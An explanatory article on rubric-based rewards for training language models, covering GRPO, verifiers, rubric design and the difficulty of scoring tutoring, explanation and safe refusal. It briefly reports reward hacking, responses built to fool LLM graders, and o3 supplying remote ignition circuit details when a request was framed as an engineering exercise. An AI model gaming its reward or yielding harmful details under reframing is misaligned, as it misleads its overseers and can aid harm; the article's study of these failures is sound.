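# Rubric rewards: training language models on teaching, explanation and safe refusal when no automatic check exists

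## How language models are trained on rewards, and what a rubric adds

A rubric reward is a training signal for language models that comes from a list of written criteria. A grader, usually a second language model, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a formula combines those decisions into one score. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to produce responses that score highly. Developers use rubric rewards when no program can decide whether an answer is right, as in tutoring a pupil, explaining an idea to a beginner, or declining a dangerous request while still helping with its harmless part. They have this problem less often in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare the final number with the correct answer or run the code.

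### The training loop

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats a short cycle. The training program draws a prompt from a collection, and the model being trained, called the policy, generates several responses. The responses differ because the policy picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, according to probabilities it computes. Each response then receives a numerical reward. An update adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of high-reward responses more probable and those of low-reward responses less probable, and the cycle starts again with new prompts. This process does not require example answers. During this stage the policy learns about quality only through the reward, so flaws in the reward affect what it learns.

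Much of the research on rubric rewards uses an update rule called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model to solve mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, so that responses can be reinforced for doing better than expected. GRPO doesn't need that network because it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16.

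For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its distance from the group's mean, in standard deviations. Suppose the policy answers a maths question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update reinforces the first and discourages the rest. In the basic version every token of a response carries the same advantage, which means that a pointless closing paragraph in the correct answer gets exactly as much encouragement as the line that solved the problem. Two further terms in the objective keep training stable: one limits how far a single update can profit from moving the policy, and the other penalises drift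 away from a reference copy of the model.

Because the formula counts only differences within a group, a grader that is uniformly too generous does no harm. If every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) explains that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 produce advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, but so do rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58, where the whole spread might be grader noise.

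The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same side effect for right-or-wrong rewards, where questions get extra weight if nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Dropping the division would remove that bias, but the book notes that questions the policy almost always gets wrong would then count for less, even though the rare correct answers to them may be just what it should learn from.

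### Where the reward comes from

GRPO works with any source of numbers. Before rubrics, developers had mainly used three.

A verifier is an automatic check that determines whether a response is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the usual name for training on such checks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A function inspects the response and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing if it is not. For a maths problem, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the model must put its final answer in a box where a rule can find it; for a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, on accuracy checks like these and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. Its developers chose not to use learned reward models because they had observed that these are prone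 to reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

Verifiers can only score tasks whose outcome a program can check, and even on those tasks they make mistakes. They reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives corrections for both kinds of error.

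When no verifier exists, the established substitute is a preference reward model. People read two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and a model learns from many of these choices to predict which responses people will prefer. Its output serves as the reward. The method works for almost any task, including creative writing, but the model tends to rely on surface features, and Gunjal and colleagues name response length, formatting quirks and annotator biases. Another problem, which Wolfe describes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, is that a preference label combines every dimension of quality into one choice. The label is the same whether an annotator picks a response for its accuracy or for its friendly tone.

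The third source is an existing language model acting as an LLM judge. A developer asks it to rate the whole response, say from 1 to 10, and rescales the rating to lie between 0 and 1. This overall score takes even less work to set up, because it requires no preference data and no new model, but it reflects the judge's biases. Wolfe lists several, including a bias toward long responses and text the judge itself produced, and a tendency to cluster ratings on a few values of the scale. Clustering is a particular problem under GRPO, because there is no training signal if the judge gives all sixteen responses a 7.

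Developers often combine different sources of reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the last stage of training for DeepSeek-R1 kept rule-based rewards for reasoning and added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. This extended the training to tasks without a verifier, but the reward on those tasks was a single number from a learned model, with no stated reasons.

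### What a rubric is

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a response, each describing one thing to look for. A human or machine grader reads the response and judges each criterion, usually as "met" or "not met". Each criterion has a numerical weight for how much it counts. In the simplest scheme, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

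The table shows a possible rubric for the question "Why does the Moon have phases?" and the verdicts on four invented responses. Response A is complete. Response B gives the right explanation without an example. Response C states only that the Moon looks different during the month because it moves around the Earth. Response D wrongly attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow, though it correctly puts the new Moon between the Earth and the Sun.

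| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the correct cause: the Sun lights half of the Moon, and the share of the lit half that we can see changes as the Moon orbits the Earth | 5 | met | met | not met | not met |
| Is free of the claim that the Earth's shadow causes the phases | 3 | met | met | met | not met |
| Gives the correct position of the Moon for at least one phase | 2 | met | not met | not met | met |
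| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Advantage | | 1.27 | 0.67 | −0.82 | −1.12 |

An all-or-nothing check that only response A passes would give A an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so training would discourage response B, a good answer without an example, exactly as much as the one that gets the astronomy wrong. With the rubric, B scores above the group's mean and training reinforces it. A developer can also look up which verdict made B score lower than A, which an overall score of 8 out of 10 would not allow.

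The example also shows a weakness. Response C earns its 0.3 only for avoiding an error, so "I don't know" would earn the same score and beat response D.

A rubric need not replace the other kinds of reward. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, which a program can check. Most rubric training also still uses an LLM judge, but asks it narrower questions, such as whether a response contains a particular claim instead of how good the response is. Narrower questions are often easier to answer consistently, though a judge that gets the astronomy wrong will also get the first criterion wrong.

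In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and "verifiable", meaning that they are intended for independent, reproducible judgement. This sense of "verifiable" is looser than the one in RLVR. It describes an aim of the design, so whether two graders actually reach the same verdicts has to be measured.

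Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide quality. Chen and colleagues adapt three grain sizes from educational assessment:

- A holistic rubric leads to one judgement of the whole response, such as a rating of the Moon answer from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues treat it as a precursor of rubric-based evaluation, since it leaves quality undivided.
- An analytic rubric has a separate scale for each dimension, perhaps accuracy from 1 to 5 and clarity from 1 to 5.
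- An atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition, as in the table.

Most rubrics that researchers have turned into rewards are close to the atomic end. Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to add up, and the grader doesn't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4 for clarity. But they can be a poor fit for qualities that come in degrees, because a yes-or-no criterion can't record that an explanation is fairly clear.

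### A short history of the idea

Rubrics address disagreement between graders, a problem much older than language models. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, had 53 readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, scientists, lawyers, editors and business executives. They graded by their own standards, because the study's purpose was to find out where they disagreed. Of the nine possible grades, 94% of the papers received at least seven, and every paper received at least five. The median correlation between readers was 0.31. Statistical analysis traced some of the disagreement to five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good.

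Scoring guides were a way to settle such standards in advance. The testing specialist James Popham wrote in *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (ASCD, 1997) that people who scored pupils' essays had begun calling their scoring rules "rubrics" a couple of decades earlier. In his account, a school rubric has criteria with equal or unequal weights, a description of each level of quality, and a holistic or analytic scoring strategy. Atomic rubrics drop the descriptions of levels, and many educators would call the result a checklist.

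*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced written standards into the training of language models. The method, from the AI company Anthropic, was designed to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, using only about ten principles in plain language. In the first stage, a model answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. It then repeatedly criticised and rewrote its answer, using a principle drawn at random each time. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final rewrites. In the second stage, that model produced pairs of responses, and a language model chose the better of each pair according to a principle. These choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

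Bai and colleagues used written principles partly to make it easier to see what a model was being taught. Training on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of labels, and they argued that nobody could read that many and summarise what they taught together. A list of ten principles fits on a page, and a developer can change it without collecting new labels. In comparisons by crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human feedback. The researchers acknowledged, however, that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

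In Constitutional AI, a model used written principles to choose the better of two responses. A preference model trained on those choices then gave each response a single score. This was not yet a rubric reward, because nobody could trace a given score back to a particular principle.

Wolfe describes a slow transition in which the instructions for LLM judges grew more detailed until they amounted to rubrics. Rule-based rewards for safety (2024) made yes-or-no propositions about a response part of the reward. HealthBench (2025), a medical benchmark, added criteria that physicians had written for each conversation, but used them to test models rather than train them. Later in 2025, *Rubrics as Rewards* used such prompt-specific lists as the reward in GRPO. Popham had counted task-specific criteria among the flaws of school rubrics because, although scorers agree on them more readily, pupils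 who read them learn nothing they can use on the next task. This objection has less force when the policy trains on thousands of different rubrics and is never shown them.

By mid-2026, a survey by Chen and colleagues listed rubrics for legal reasoning, translation, video and software agents, along with methods that write new criteria during training. In much of this work, language models both write the rubrics and do the grading. The survey also cites evidence that the quality of model-written rubrics and the consistency of their graders can degrade substantially.

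## Why teaching, explanation and safe refusal resist automatic checks

Rubrics and their graders can both be unreliable, so developers normally prefer a verifier when they can use one. They can't for much of what people ask of language models. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended tasks such as creative writing, advice and explanation.

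### What a verifier needs

A program can decide whether a response is correct if the task meets four conditions:

- The developer can settle what counts as correct before the policy responds.
- The text of the response is enough to recognise a correct result.
- The verdict doesn't depend on who reads the response.
- The test is cheap enough to run on every response during training.

The question "What is 17 × 24?" meets all four conditions. The developer stores the number 408, a program looks for it in the response, and 408 is correct no matter who asks. A Sudoku also meets them, even if nobody has stored the solution, because the rules determine which grids are correct.

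*Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives a similar list. It says a task is easy to train on if everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. It adds that developers can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. Reading a program to check whether it is correct is slow, but a computer can run it against prepared tests in seconds. Sometimes preparation removes only part of the work. For the task "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but someone still has to look up the names that aren't on it.

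Even when all four conditions hold, a verifier checks only the result. A correct final answer can follow from flawed steps, which Chen and colleagues call "spurious reasoning". Teaching, explanation and safe refusal often have no single result to test.

### Teaching

A tutor's reply should change what a pupil can later do alone, but the text of the reply doesn't show whether it has. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) takes its title from a problem that education researchers described in 2007: a pupil who gets too little help gets stuck, but a tutor who gives too much has done the work. A complete and correct solution to a maths problem would earn full marks as an answer, but it can be the wrong reply to a pupil who is trying to solve the problem.

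Language models tend to give too much help. Macina and colleagues attribute this partly to training text in which answers directly follow questions, and partly to reward schemes that score one reply at a time. Such schemes rate a question as unhelpful even if it helps the student three turns later.

Students can do better in practice while learning less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface, and others with a version whose prompts were meant to protect learning. The ordinary interface raised practice grades by 48% and the protective version by 127%. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary interface did 17% worse than students who had never had either tool. The protective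 version largely avoided this loss. A reward based on practice grades would have correctly ranked the protective version above the ordinary interface, but it would also have wrongly ranked the ordinary interface above no tool.

Checking the wording of a tutor's reply doesn't show whether it teaches well, either. If a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, one tutor might reply, "One half is three sixths, and one third is two sixths. How many sixths does that make?" Another might reply, "Is 2/5 more or less than 1/2? What does that tell you about your answer?" Neither reply contains a false statement or gives the answer, 5/6, so a program that looks for wrong arithmetic or a leaked answer would pass both. But the first reply leaves the pupil nothing to do except add three and two, while the second lets the pupil notice that the sum came out smaller than one of its parts.

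That comparison is for a pupil who has just made the mistake. The reply about sixths may be better for a pupil who has been stuck for twenty minutes, so the ranking also depends on the pupil.

### Explanation

The quality of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows. Educational psychologists call one form of this the expertise reversal effect, in which instruction that helps beginners can be useless or even harmful to people who know more. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes a series of studies in which readers with little background understood a text better when it spelled more out, while readers with enough background understood a leaner text better. It also describes a study in which a long verbal explanation of an equation did not help advanced students, who could follow the equation by itself. *Rethinking pre-training* attributes the effect to redundancy,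 since experienced readers have to process material they don't need.

Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis of 60 studies. Learners with little prior knowledge benefited from more support, while those with a lot benefited from less.

Even testing the readers can miss the effect if the test is the wrong kind. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* reports an experiment with 93 students on statistical data analysis. The researchers gave some students a fuller introductory text to make them relative experts, then gave explanations to half of each group. The reversal appeared on the transfer test, which asked students to apply what they had learned to something new, but not on the memory test.

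Users sometimes specify the reader in the prompt, for instance by requesting an explanation for a ten-year-old. The grader then knows which reader to imagine, but a program still can't work out what that reader would understand.

Factual accuracy is easier to check but leaves a lot out. Consider two answers to the question of why the Earth has seasons:

- "The Earth's axis tilts by about 23.4 degrees. As the Earth orbits the Sun, this tilt causes the seasons, which is why July is summer in Paris and winter in Sydney."
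- "The Earth's axis tilts by about 23.4 degrees, so in July the northern half leans towards the Sun. Sunlight then reaches Paris at a steeper angle, which concentrates it on less ground, and the days are longer. In Sydney it is the other way round."

Both answers mention the tilt and give the right angle, and a fact-checker would accept every sentence in them. But the shorter one doesn't explain why the tilt makes any place warmer. A beginner might not notice this, because the answer is worded confidently and ends with a familiar example. They could be persuaded without learning how seasons work.

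### Safe refusal

The right response to a request that could lead to harm depends partly on the user's intent, which the model usually can't know. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example from o3, which OpenAI had trained either to comply or to refuse. The model gave full specifications for a circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a more direct request for the same information.

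Some requests are "dual-use", meaning they have both legitimate and harmful purposes. A fireworks technician and someone planning an attack could send the same request. A model can therefore go wrong by helping with harm or by refusing a request it could have answered safely. A verifier that checked only for refusals would train the model to refuse everything.

A model can also give useful partial help, such as an outline without operational details, or decline one part of a request and help with a safer one. Under OpenAI's revised policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which depends on what the reader could already do. Yuan and colleagues add that if the user has stated a clear intent to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that the policy otherwise allows. Whether a response is right therefore depends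 on the prompt.

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that vagueness is a poor sign of safety, so a program that rejects numbered steps and exact quantities would still let unsafe answers through. The benchmark has 115 tasks, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the request. On the ambiguous versions, answers that stayed general but kept to the risky topic were often still unsafe, because an overview can reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. Models were also less consistently safe when users asked for explanations or troubleshooting than when they asked for plans and procedures, where the risk is easier to see.

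The best of the 20 models, GPT-5.4, scored 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts helpfulness only if the response is safe. The average was 0.42. A score of 1 isn't realistic, since some of the requests are malicious and a model can safely help very little with those. But GPT-5.4 reached only 0.63 on the ambiguous requests alone. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded all the responses, so its mistakes affect these figures.

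Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. One model replies, "I can't help with stealing cars. Theft is a crime." Another replies, "I can't help with stealing cars. But thieves often relay the signal from a key inside the house, so keep yours in a signal-blocking pouch." Simple checks would not distinguish these replies, because both contain a refusal, neither names equipment or gives a procedure, and everything in them is true. But the longer reply is much better for a worried car owner, and it gives a thief very little help.

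### The boundary runs between criteria

When a developer divides the quality of a response into criteria, a program can still check some of them, just as it can check a maths answer. A program can find a wrong number, a missing citation or a leaked solution. The table sorts some criteria for the three examples by whether a program can check them.

| Task | A program can check whether the reply... | A grader has to judge whether the reply... |
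|---|---|---|
| Helping with 1/2 + 1/3 | avoids the string "5/6" | leaves the pupil a step worth working out |
| Explaining the seasons | gives a tilt between 23 and 24 degrees | connects the tilt to how strongly the Sun heats the ground |
| Answering about car theft | avoids every device on a prepared list | would make a theft easier |

A program that searches for the exact text "5/6" will miss a reply that says "five sixths", so even a criterion that looks fully checkable may need a backup check.

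Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built a training method called RLR3 on this division. They trained models to answer questions about images, including diagrams, charts and documents. RLR3 works as follows:

1. Several advanced language models each draft a rubric for a question, and a further step merges the drafts. A tag on each criterion specifies which program should check it, or that none can.
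2. If a criterion has a program, a language model acts as an extractor. It reads the response and copies out the relevant value, such as a time or an option letter, without seeing the correct value. The program then compares the two.
3. If a criterion has no program, the same language model acts as a judge. It compares the response with a reference text and awards 0, 0.5 or 1.
4. A formula combines the scores into one reward, which GRPO uses to update the policy.

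Yu and colleagues restrict programs to checking values that the extractor found in the response. Otherwise a rubric could have the extractor, which is a language model, judge whether the response describes a man's position correctly, and the program would only confirm that the extractor answered "true". They also hide the image from the extractor and the judge, because a grader that can see the image may work out the answer itself and credit the response with it.

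In the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their grader, programs check about 61% of the criteria. They compared RLR3 with ordinary RLVR on three training collections, using the average score over 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training. RLVR raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on the three collections, and RLR3 to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. (The paper describes the gain on the collection called OpenMMR as the smallest, but in its own results table it is the largest.)

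These gains are modest, and the experiment has two limitations. For both methods, the researchers reported the saved version of the model that did best on the same 15 benchmarks, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. RLR3 also adds criteria that RLVR doesn't have, and it rescales and combines their scores differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using programs where possible.

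A separate audit of the grader comes closer to testing that effect. Yu and colleagues gave the grader 1,000 deliberately bad responses, along with ordinary ones. Replacing the programs with a judge hardly changed accuracy on the ordinary responses (95.0% with programs, 95.3% without). But the grader then gave undeserved credit more often to responses that never gave a final answer (15.1%, up from 11.5%) and to responses designed to fool it (21.2%, up from 18.0%).

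One question asked which component of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The response discussed combustion and heat at length and referred to "the main heat exchange vessel", but never named the boiler. The extractor found no answer to copy, so the program gave 0. The judge noted that the word was missing but gave full credit because the description matched what a boiler does.

Programs did not remove the problem, since an 18% rate of undeserved credit is still high. On responses designed to fool the grader, the rate was higher for program-checked criteria (21.4%) than for judged ones (13.7%). This shows that the extractor is a weak point, because a program can only compare the value the extractor gives it. The two groups contain different criteria, so we can't conclude from these rates that judges are safer.

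RLR3's results also come from tasks that mostly have a short correct answer. Yu and colleagues did not test tutoring or refusals, and a program could probably check a smaller share of the criteria in a tutoring rubric.

### Three reasons for having no verifier

How much a rubric can help with the remaining criteria depends on why they have no verifier. The standard may take too much work to apply, people may not agree on a standard, or the outcome may appear only later. A criterion can have more than one of these problems.

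Rubrics help most by reducing the time people spend checking responses. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* notes that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. This is true even if everyone agrees on what would make a claim false. With 10,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, a person who spent five minutes on every response would need over 13,000 hours to grade them all once. If an expert instead spends twenty minutes writing a rubric for each prompt, that takes about 3,300 hours, and an LLM judge can apply the rubrics in every pass through the data. The rubric works like a less complete answer key. It can list the facts that a good answer should contain and some common errors, but not every false claim that a response might make.

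This arrangement assumes that judging is easier than writing, which Motwani and colleagues tested on short stories. Small language models wrote several stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and selected the one that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the selected stories over unselected ones more than half the time, and did so more often as the number of candidates grew. GPT-5.2's judgement was a proxy for quality, but people later preferred stories from a model trained on such pairwise comparisons to stories from the original model in 70.5% of cases. The result may not carry over to tutoring, where the judge has to assess whether a pupil will learn from a reply.

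A rubric can make graders apply one standard consistently, but when people disagree about the standard, someone has to choose it. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing used to require a refusal if a prompt sought advice or instructions, or closely resembled a request for them. The revised policy allows a broad overview of common methods used by car thieves, so the same response can fail under the old policy and pass under the new one. A rubric could express either policy, and a grader could apply it very reliably, but that would not settle which policy is better. Someone also has to choose how much an explanation should simplify and how long a tutor should let a pupil struggle.

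When an outcome appears only later, a rubric can reward only the features that its writers expect to lead to it. Developers rarely learn what a user did with an answer about a dangerous subject. They can test pupils after a course of lessons, but not after each of the many thousands of replies that a policy generates in training. A criterion such as "asks the pupil to justify a step" is a hypothesis about teaching until experiments with pupils show whether it predicts learning.

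Simulated pupils shorten the wait for learning results, but the tutor's conduct still needs its own criteria. Macina and colleagues trained a tutor on how well a simulated pupil later solved a new problem, with the tutor's words hidden during the test. The tutor no longer gained reward by revealing solutions, but it wasn't penalized for doing so either. Without separate checks for correctness and for revealing the solution, it still revealed the solution in 61% of dialogues.

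## Writing the criteria

A developer who wants to reward a tutor both for being correct and for holding back the solution needs a criterion for each. An expert can write the criteria by hand, or a language model can generate them. The model can work from a reference answer, which someone has already accepted as good, or from the differences between better and worse responses. It can also write criteria from the prompt alone, which takes the least effort but often produces poor ones.

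### What makes a criterion gradable

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric:

- **Expert grounding.** The criteria contain the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions that a specialist would consider necessary.
- **Coverage.** They span several dimensions of quality, such as accuracy, completeness, style and safety, and they include common errors, which the paper calls "pitfalls".
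- **Stated importance.** A factual mistake costs more than a clumsy sentence.
- **Grading in isolation.** A grader can decide each criterion separately, without outside context or specialist knowledge.

The last requirement has the most effect on wording. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give their rubric-writing model paired examples of bad and good criteria. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" is bad because the grader has to know the capital. Adding "is Ottawa" fixes it. The model should split a criterion that joins two facts with "and", so that a response with only one right still gets credit for it. A "yes" should also always mean that the response is good.

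It is easy to write a criterion that rewards a bad response by mistake. In a sample medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, one pitfall is that the response doesn't mention the risks of correcting a patient's acidosis too fast, so a grader would have to answer "yes" when the response leaves them out. This works if a "yes" subtracts points, as the weight of −1 beside the criterion suggests. But the paper's weighted sum adds points for every pitfall marked as met, so if the criterion was used as printed, a response would gain points by leaving out the risks.

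*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion "constitutive" if it contains the knowledge needed to grade it, and "presupposing" if it leaves that knowledge to the grader. "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing" is presupposing. A constitutive version would name hydrogen bonding as the cause. The researchers compared four LLM judges with a fifth and found more agreement on constitutive criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones, but the 0.61 figure comes from only 59 verdicts.

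Take the vague criterion "Explains accurately why the Earth has seasons". A gradable version might be:

1. States that the Earth's axis tilts.
2. States that sunlight reaches the half leaning towards the Sun at a steeper angle.
3. States that steeper sunlight concentrates on less ground.
4. States that the half leaning towards the Sun has longer days.
5. Is free of the claim that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun.

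An answer that gives only the tilt and its angle meets criteria 1 and 5, while one that also explains the heating can meet all five. A grader who knows no astronomy could make these judgements. But the new list would penalise a correct explanation that uses another argument, such as one based on the energy a square metre of ground receives in a day. It also has no criterion for whether a beginner would understand the answer.

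### Criteria written by experts

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and Gunjal and colleagues report about 48,000 clinician-written criteria for them, or roughly ten per conversation. *Rubricon* (2026) describes the criteria as weighted by importance. Because each conversation has its own list, a criterion can name the drug or warning sign that matters there.

*RubricRAG* (2026) tested whether this level of detail helps. The good response outscored the bad one more often under human-written rubrics for a single query than under coarser human-written rubrics. A model wrote the bad responses from randomly chosen rubrics, which may have made them easy to spot.

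*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how people wrote criteria for a benchmark of 1,147 response pairs. Two annotators independently wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. They didn't see the responses, so they couldn't shape the criteria to favour one response. They also included requirements that the user had left unstated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only what both annotators supported and removing subjective items.

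The last step makes grading more reliable, but it could remove a lot from a rubric for teaching. Two good teachers may well disagree about how soon to give a hint, and a rubric limited to what they agree on would leave out the timing of hints.

### Criteria written from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues had models write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Each model was given the question and a reference answer, wrote a list of criteria, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question.

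One of their sample rubrics shows how this can go wrong. It was written for a chemistry question about the solubility of boric acid and the effect of "immulcifiers", which is not a chemical term (the writer may have meant emulsifiers). The reference answer was a single sentence about boric acid, but the model wrote an "important" criterion requiring the response to explain how immulcifiers modify solubility. A response that questioned the word would probably fail this criterion, while one that made up an explanation could pass.

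To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. They scored its test answers using criteria written by physicians.

| Training signal | Test score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
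| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Reference answers raised the result for model-written rubrics by 3.9 points. They also helped without a rubric, since a judge that saw the reference answer did almost as well (31.7%) as rubrics written without reference answers. The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than that judge, but a gap of 0.3 points doesn't support this.

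The 1.1-point gap between human-written and model-written rubrics is also too small to rank them. The paper reports 37.2% elsewhere for what looks like the same setup as the 35.9% entry, so the results seem to vary by at least that much. Still, human-written rubrics had no clear lead even on a test scored with physicians' criteria. A developer with good reference answers may not need experts to write the rubrics as well, though someone still has to supply the answers.

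The score also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. Without reference answers, rubrics written by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%. Rubrics by five other models led to lower scores, down to 31.1% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Those by a smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, led to a slightly higher 31.9%.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested how much a rubric needs to cover. Training on essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for full rubrics. Removing only the pitfall criteria changed nothing. They suggest that models are bad at writing pitfall criteria because this requires predicting which mistakes the policy will make.

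### Why one list doesn't suit every prompt

Training may require thousands of rubrics if each prompt has its own, but in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiment, these worked better than one fixed list for all prompts. The fixed list had criteria such as "response is concise" and "response contains correct information". They attribute its worse results to its missing what each prompt requires and how responses to that prompt tend to fail.

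If a medical question asks for a dose, for example, most of the policy's sixteen responses may be concise and sound correct. They then get the same verdicts, so GRPO can't tell them apart. A criterion that names the right dose separates them. (The fixed list also had equal weights, so the experiment didn't test its wording alone.)

Generic criteria can still be useful alongside specific ones. In *QUBRIC*'s test of a shopping assistant, a judge using human-designed guidelines rated helpfulness at 58.7 for a model trained on generic criteria and 67.6 for one trained on criteria specific to each query. But the second model repeated recommendations and invented product identifiers. Training on both kinds of criteria largely fixed these problems without lowering the helpfulness rating.

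Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, offer a mathematical argument against fixed lists. They treat each criterion as a function $c_i$ that gives a number for any pair of prompt and response, and true quality as another such function, $R$. A reward model predicts $R$ from a weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant. Their theorem says that for any finite list of criteria, there is some $R$ for which

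$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

Even with the best weights, a weighted sum of the criteria predicts quality no better than always guessing the average. The proof constructs an $R$ that is uncorrelated with each of the criteria, and therefore with any weighted sum of them.

Suppose a tutor should give a hint if the pupil is stuck and hold back otherwise. One criterion records whether the pupil is stuck, another records whether the reply contains a hint, and all four combinations are equally common. A reply is good if both are true or both are false. Half the replies with hints are good, and so are half of those without, so no weighted sum of the two criteria helps predict quality.

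The theorem assumes that the list is fixed before anyone chooses $R$, that the score is a weighted sum, and that there are enough different prompts and responses for an uncorrelated $R$ to exist. The second assumption matters in the tutoring example, where a formula that checked whether the two verdicts match would predict quality perfectly, as would the single criterion "gives a hint if and only if the pupil is stuck".

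The theorem also doesn't show that prompt-specific rubrics are better. A procedure that writes a new rubric for each prompt and computes a score still gives one number for each pair of prompt and response. We can treat that number as a single criterion, so by the theorem there is also an $R$ that this procedure can't predict. The theorem doesn't show whether such an $R$ would resemble anything people want.

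Gupta and colleagues have another theorem in which their method, which writes criteria for each prompt, beats a list containing irrelevant criteria. But it assumes that all of their method's criteria are relevant, which is the point in dispute. They present both theorems as insight into how fixed lists can fail, not as proof that such lists do badly in practice. The survey by Chen and colleagues goes further, citing Gupta and colleagues as having shown that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex rewards. The experiments with generic lists are better evidence for that claim.

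### When a model writes criteria unaided

*RubricBench* measures how well models write criteria from the prompt alone. An LLM judge has to pick which of two responses people preferred, first without a rubric, then with criteria it has written itself, then with human-written criteria. The pairs are deliberately hard. In many of them, the rejected response is better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 50% longer than the other.

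All seven judges did better with their own criteria than with none, by between 1.6 and 19 percentage points. Human-written criteria added a further 22 to 28 points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 57.3% with no criteria, 60.4% with its own and 82.5% with human-written ones. More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human-written criteria per prompt.

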